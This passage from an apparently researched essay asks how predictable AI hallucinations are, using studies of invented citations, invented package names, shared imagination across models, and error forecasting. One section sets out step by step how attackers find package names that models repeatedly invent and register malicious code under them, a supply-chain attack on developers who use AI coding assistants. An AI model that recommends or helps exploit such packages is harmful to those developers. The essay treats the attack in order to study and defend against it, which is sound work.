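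About three-quarters of the references that scored below 65 were near misses, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. So someone who knows a field's literature can expect an invented reference to resemble something in it. This may not hold for invented references that get published. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 invented references in NeurIPS conference papers, in which 66% of the references were total fabrications.

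The people credited in invented references are also predictable as a group. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases always make some references impossible to find, so they measured how far the share of such references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimated that the four collections they studied would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025 alone. Real people credited in these references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people credited in comparable real references. We would expect this if models combine a topic with the names that most often go with it, but we can't predict from it which name will appear in a particular reference.

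### Package names that come back

Software gives better evidence about exact strings. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples and checked the recommended packages against the registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for nonexistent packages, which had 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

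The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never appeared again. The remaining 18% or so fell in between. An invented name therefore tends to be either a stable part of the model's response to that prompt or a one-off.

An attacker can exploit this by asking a model common programming questions and noting which recommended packages don't exist. Rerunning each question once or twice removes nearly all the one-off names. The attacker then uploads malicious code to the registry under one of the remaining names, which costs nothing, and waits for the model to recommend it to somebody else. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a harmless test by Bar Lanyado, who had noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called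 "huggingface-cli". He registered an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads may have come from automated systems that copy whole registries.

An attacker who knows which package name a model will invent doesn't need to know why. Spracklen and colleagues looked for the causes and found that only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names belonged to packages that had disappeared since the models were trained, though they had expected many. Confusion between languages explained more, since 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Simple misspelling explained little. Only 13.4% of the names were within two single-character edits of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away.

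### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 experiment, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, a rate similar to that of the best commercial models of 2024. Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of these came from all five.

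Those 104 names are under 5% of the total, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the models. These two counts imply that when any four of the models had invented a name, the fifth had too about 80% of the time. For this small group of names, someone with no access to any training data can therefore predict a model's inventions well from the output of other companies' models.

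Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by its import name, which can differ from its name in the registry. Models may also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Both would lead separately trained models to the same mistake, much as stock phrases led Google's and Microsoft's translation systems to the same false associations. The shared names are also closer to real ones than invented names usually are, since 54 of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov had no access to the training data, so both causes are plausible but unconfirmed.

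Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, but weaker evidence that a package does. In Naser's audit, 95.6% of the titles that three or more models gave were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model gave. Length may explain part of the difference between papers and packages. A package name is often one or two words, so models that make the same wrong association will probably write the same name. A paper's title is longer, so two invented titles can differ in many more places.

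### Agreement about imaginary concepts

Models can also give the same answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had one model invent a concept, for example in physics, and write a multiple-choice question about it with one answer marked correct. Another model then answered the question without any other information. The study covered 13 models from four families, 17 subjects and 8,840 questions.

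The models chose the marked answer on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. When the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing its question, the figure rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the paragraph. Models did best on questions written by models in their own family, but they also did better than chance on every other model's questions.

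Zhou and colleagues looked for simple cues to the marked answer. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked answer was the longest in over half of the questions that followed a paragraph, but always choosing the longest would fall well short of 86%. Choosing the answer that a model rated as the most probable text also did much worse. People who answered 340 of the questions scored far below the models. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B could not do the task, while a small recent model could do it even before any instruction tuning. The ability may therefore come from something in recent pretraining data, perhaps including text that other models wrote.

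These results show that models treat similar answers as plausible, but not that two models would invent the same concept, because the second model only had to choose among four options that the first had written. Open-ended inventions can differ much more, as the invented references do.

### Where a failure occurs and what it contains

Some researchers call hallucination predictable when they mean that they can predict where it will happen. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied a world model, which predicts the next frames of a video from the previous frames and a player's or robot's actions. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, such as games and robot control, and kept ten more for testing.

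Hansen and Wang measured three warning signs while the model ran. The first was how much a predicted frame changed when the model turned it into an image and then encoded it again. The second was how much the prediction was still changing in the last steps of its calculation, and the third was how much predictions differed when the model started from different random noise. On about 9,000 unfamiliar sequences from the training tasks, each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the size of the model's error. The errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. When they used one of the measures to decide which new recordings to collect, 50 recordings per task were enough to improve the model on the ten unseen tasks.

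None of the three measures indicates what the false video will show. In the one example Hansen and Wang give, the model was shown a maze from outside its training data and could draw the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze it had been trained on. This resembles the Panama example in translation, where one recognised detail survived and familiar material filled in the rest. Hansen and Wang don't report how often this happened or test whether anyone could have predicted which maze would appear.

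Researchers can combine the two kinds of forecast, using a warning sign to estimate the chance of a failure and then knowledge of the training data to narrow down its content.

### What corpus counts can and cannot show

If fabricated text comes from the training corpus, counting the corpus should help to forecast it. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how closely models follow such counts. For any string of tokens x₁ … x_k in the corpus, the counts give the probability of the next token as

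p(x_{k+1} | x₁ … x_k) = count(x₁ … x_{k+1}) / count(x₁ … x_k)

If a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text and "Lord" follows it 70 times, the probability of "Lord" after that phrase is 0.7. A model that matched these probabilities exactly would minimise its training loss. Izzo compared them with the predictions of Pythia models, whose training text is public, on about 84,000 strings chosen to include short, long, rare and common ones. Izzo measured the difference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the counts give 0.7 and 0.3 and the model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

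For 20% of the strings the match was almost perfect, with a distance of at most 0.0056. The distances for the rest had a long tail, and some strings were almost completely mismatched. Larger models and longer training generally brought the predictions closer to the counts.

Izzo also compared models of the same size trained on the same corpus, but in different orders and from different random starting points. At the larger sizes, two such models were closer to each other on average than either was to the counts. A second model trained on the same data would therefore predict the first model's output better than the counts would, because the two models generalise in similar ways. This fits the evidence on package names, where other models were good at predicting the invented names that models shared.

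A more basic limitation is that the formula applies only to strings that occur in the corpus. The word "dog" repeated nineteen times presumably doesn't, so there is nothing to count. Counts are also unreliable for tokens that barely appeared in training. Such a token's vector may have changed little from its random starting values, so its effect on the output could be almost arbitrary.

Tracing an output back to its source is no easier. *DebugLM* (2026) tested a standard method that matches the words of an output against the training text. The method only had to identify which of five datasets each output came from, and it was right 58% of the time on average. It was right about 96% of the time on two of the datasets, but never on another, where the outputs were very short. Many fabricated outputs are just as short, and a search for "thank you" would match so many documents that the result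 would be of little use.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even perfect knowledge of a model doesn't guarantee an exact forecast if its errors change from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. One model always gives 14, so its squared error is 4² = 16, all of it from bias. Another gives 6 or 14 with equal probability. Its average is 10, so it has no bias. Each answer is 4 away from that average, so the variance is 16. Both models have the same average squared error, but only the first model's next answer can be predicted with certainty.

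For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. They collected answers from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 per question, and calculated the share of the error that came from variance. This share rose with the length of the models' reasoning. It was also higher for longer answers than for shorter answers to the same question, which were about equally accurate, so question difficulty can't fully explain the rise. Among Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

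Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing the bias. In the example, averaging eight answers would reduce the second model's error from 16 to 2 and leave the first model's at 16. A system that combines many attempts should therefore make fewer errors, and a larger share of them should be predictable.

The split concerns particular answers, though, and errors that differ between runs can still share a form or domain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Nobody could have confidently predicted July 3, but a prediction that the answer would be a real date in the requested format would have been right every time. The one-off package names also looked like package names. Variation between runs therefore limits predictions of exact strings much more than predictions of form or domain.

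### Making a forecast and scoring it

It is easy to look at a fabricated output and find something like it in the training data afterwards. A fair test requires writing the forecast down first. For a translation model whose training data is available, a developer could do this in five steps:

1. Run the model on null inputs, such as an empty source or a repeated syllable, and on degraded ones, such as real sentences with most of the words scrambled. Run each several times with the usual decoding settings.
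2. Sort the outputs by form and domain, and list the phrases and whole sentences that recur.
3. Compare them with the training corpus, counting both the whole corpus and the pairs that the model predicts badly.
4. Write down probabilities for the next set of failures.
5. Collect failures on new inputs, and score the forecast against a baseline that knows only how common each kind of text is in general.

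Suppose a developer does this for a system that translates a language with little data into English. The numbers in this example are invented. The new inputs produce 200 fabricated translations, and the table compares three forecasts of their domain.

| Domain | Developer's forecast | Share of training text | Share of general English | Fabricated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 110 |
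| News | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 40 |
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 20 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Average loss | 1.18 | 1.25 | 3.09 | |

The loss, as in training, is −log of the probability that a forecast gives to each output's domain, so lower is better. The developer's forecast has a loss 1.91 lower than the forecast based on general English, so it gave the actual domain about 6.8 times as much probability on a typical output. A forecast that uses only each domain's share of the training text does nearly as well, so in this case almost all the benefit came from knowing the corpus. The null inputs raised the probability by only about 8%.

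The developer also makes a single forecast at each level, while the baseline chooses whatever is most common in general English.

| Level | Developer's forecast | Correct, of 200 | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A fluent sentence | 170 | 170 |
| Domain | Scripture | 110 | 30 |
| Phrase | Contains one of ten listed phrases | 50 | 4 |
| Exact string | Is one of ten listed sentences | 16 | 0 |

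A hit rate means little unless it is compared with a baseline. The forecast of form is right most often, but it is no better than the baseline, because anyone would expect a translator to write sentences. The ten exact sentences cover only 8% of the outputs, but the baseline would not have predicted any of them.

The null inputs also have to resemble the inputs that cause the failures that matter. Whisper produced different text when researchers changed only the length of a recording, so a list made from empty sources may not transfer to real sentences in a barely known language. If it doesn't, the score in the fifth step should show it. The forecast also assumes that the translation is fabricated, and the chance of that needs a separate estimate, perhaps from warning signs like those in the world-model study.

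### Filters, cleaner data and better tests

The most direct use of a forecast is to filter output, as with the list of stock phrases for Whisper. For code, *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is still writing them. But checking names against the registry works poorly once attackers, or anyone else, have registered the invented ones. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that first checks whether a package exists and then judges its name and registry details. Half of the packages it flagged were real but low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, which an existence check alone would have missed.

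Attackers don't seem to have registered most of the available names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the registered packages contained malware. Churilov's list of the names that all five models had invented was accidentally public for most of that time. The names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also recommended at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed.

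A forecast can also guide changes to the training data. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on its own and other models' answers, after removing every answer that contained an invented package. Fine-tuning reduced the model's rate of inventing packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also reduced its score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Removing a known faulty pairing from the original data might do less harm, but they didn't try that.

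Test designers can use forecasts of a model's errors to choose inputs. In Churilov's experiment, popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow led to invented package names in 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions, and questions that a language model had written from package descriptions led to them in 4.8% to 5.4%. A test with only popular questions would have missed much of the problem. Translation and speech tests could likewise include nonsense, silence and unfamiliar subjects, and report what the model wrote as well as how often it failed.

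Predictable errors can be hard to notice. A nurse who reads "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray" in place of a patient's words will realise something is wrong. If the same system had learned mainly from medical leaflets, it might have produced a sensible instruction about taking tablets with food. That error would be just as predictable, but the nurse would have little reason to doubt it. Training a system on text from the field where people will use it should reduce its errors, but it also makes the remaining ones look more like correct output.

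Hallucinated references already get through checks in scientific publishing. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them pass moderation at arXiv, a site for research papers, where the moderators don't routinely check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to publication in journals. Editors and usually reviewers had read the papers by then, but 85.3% of the hallucinated references in the preprints were still in the published versions.
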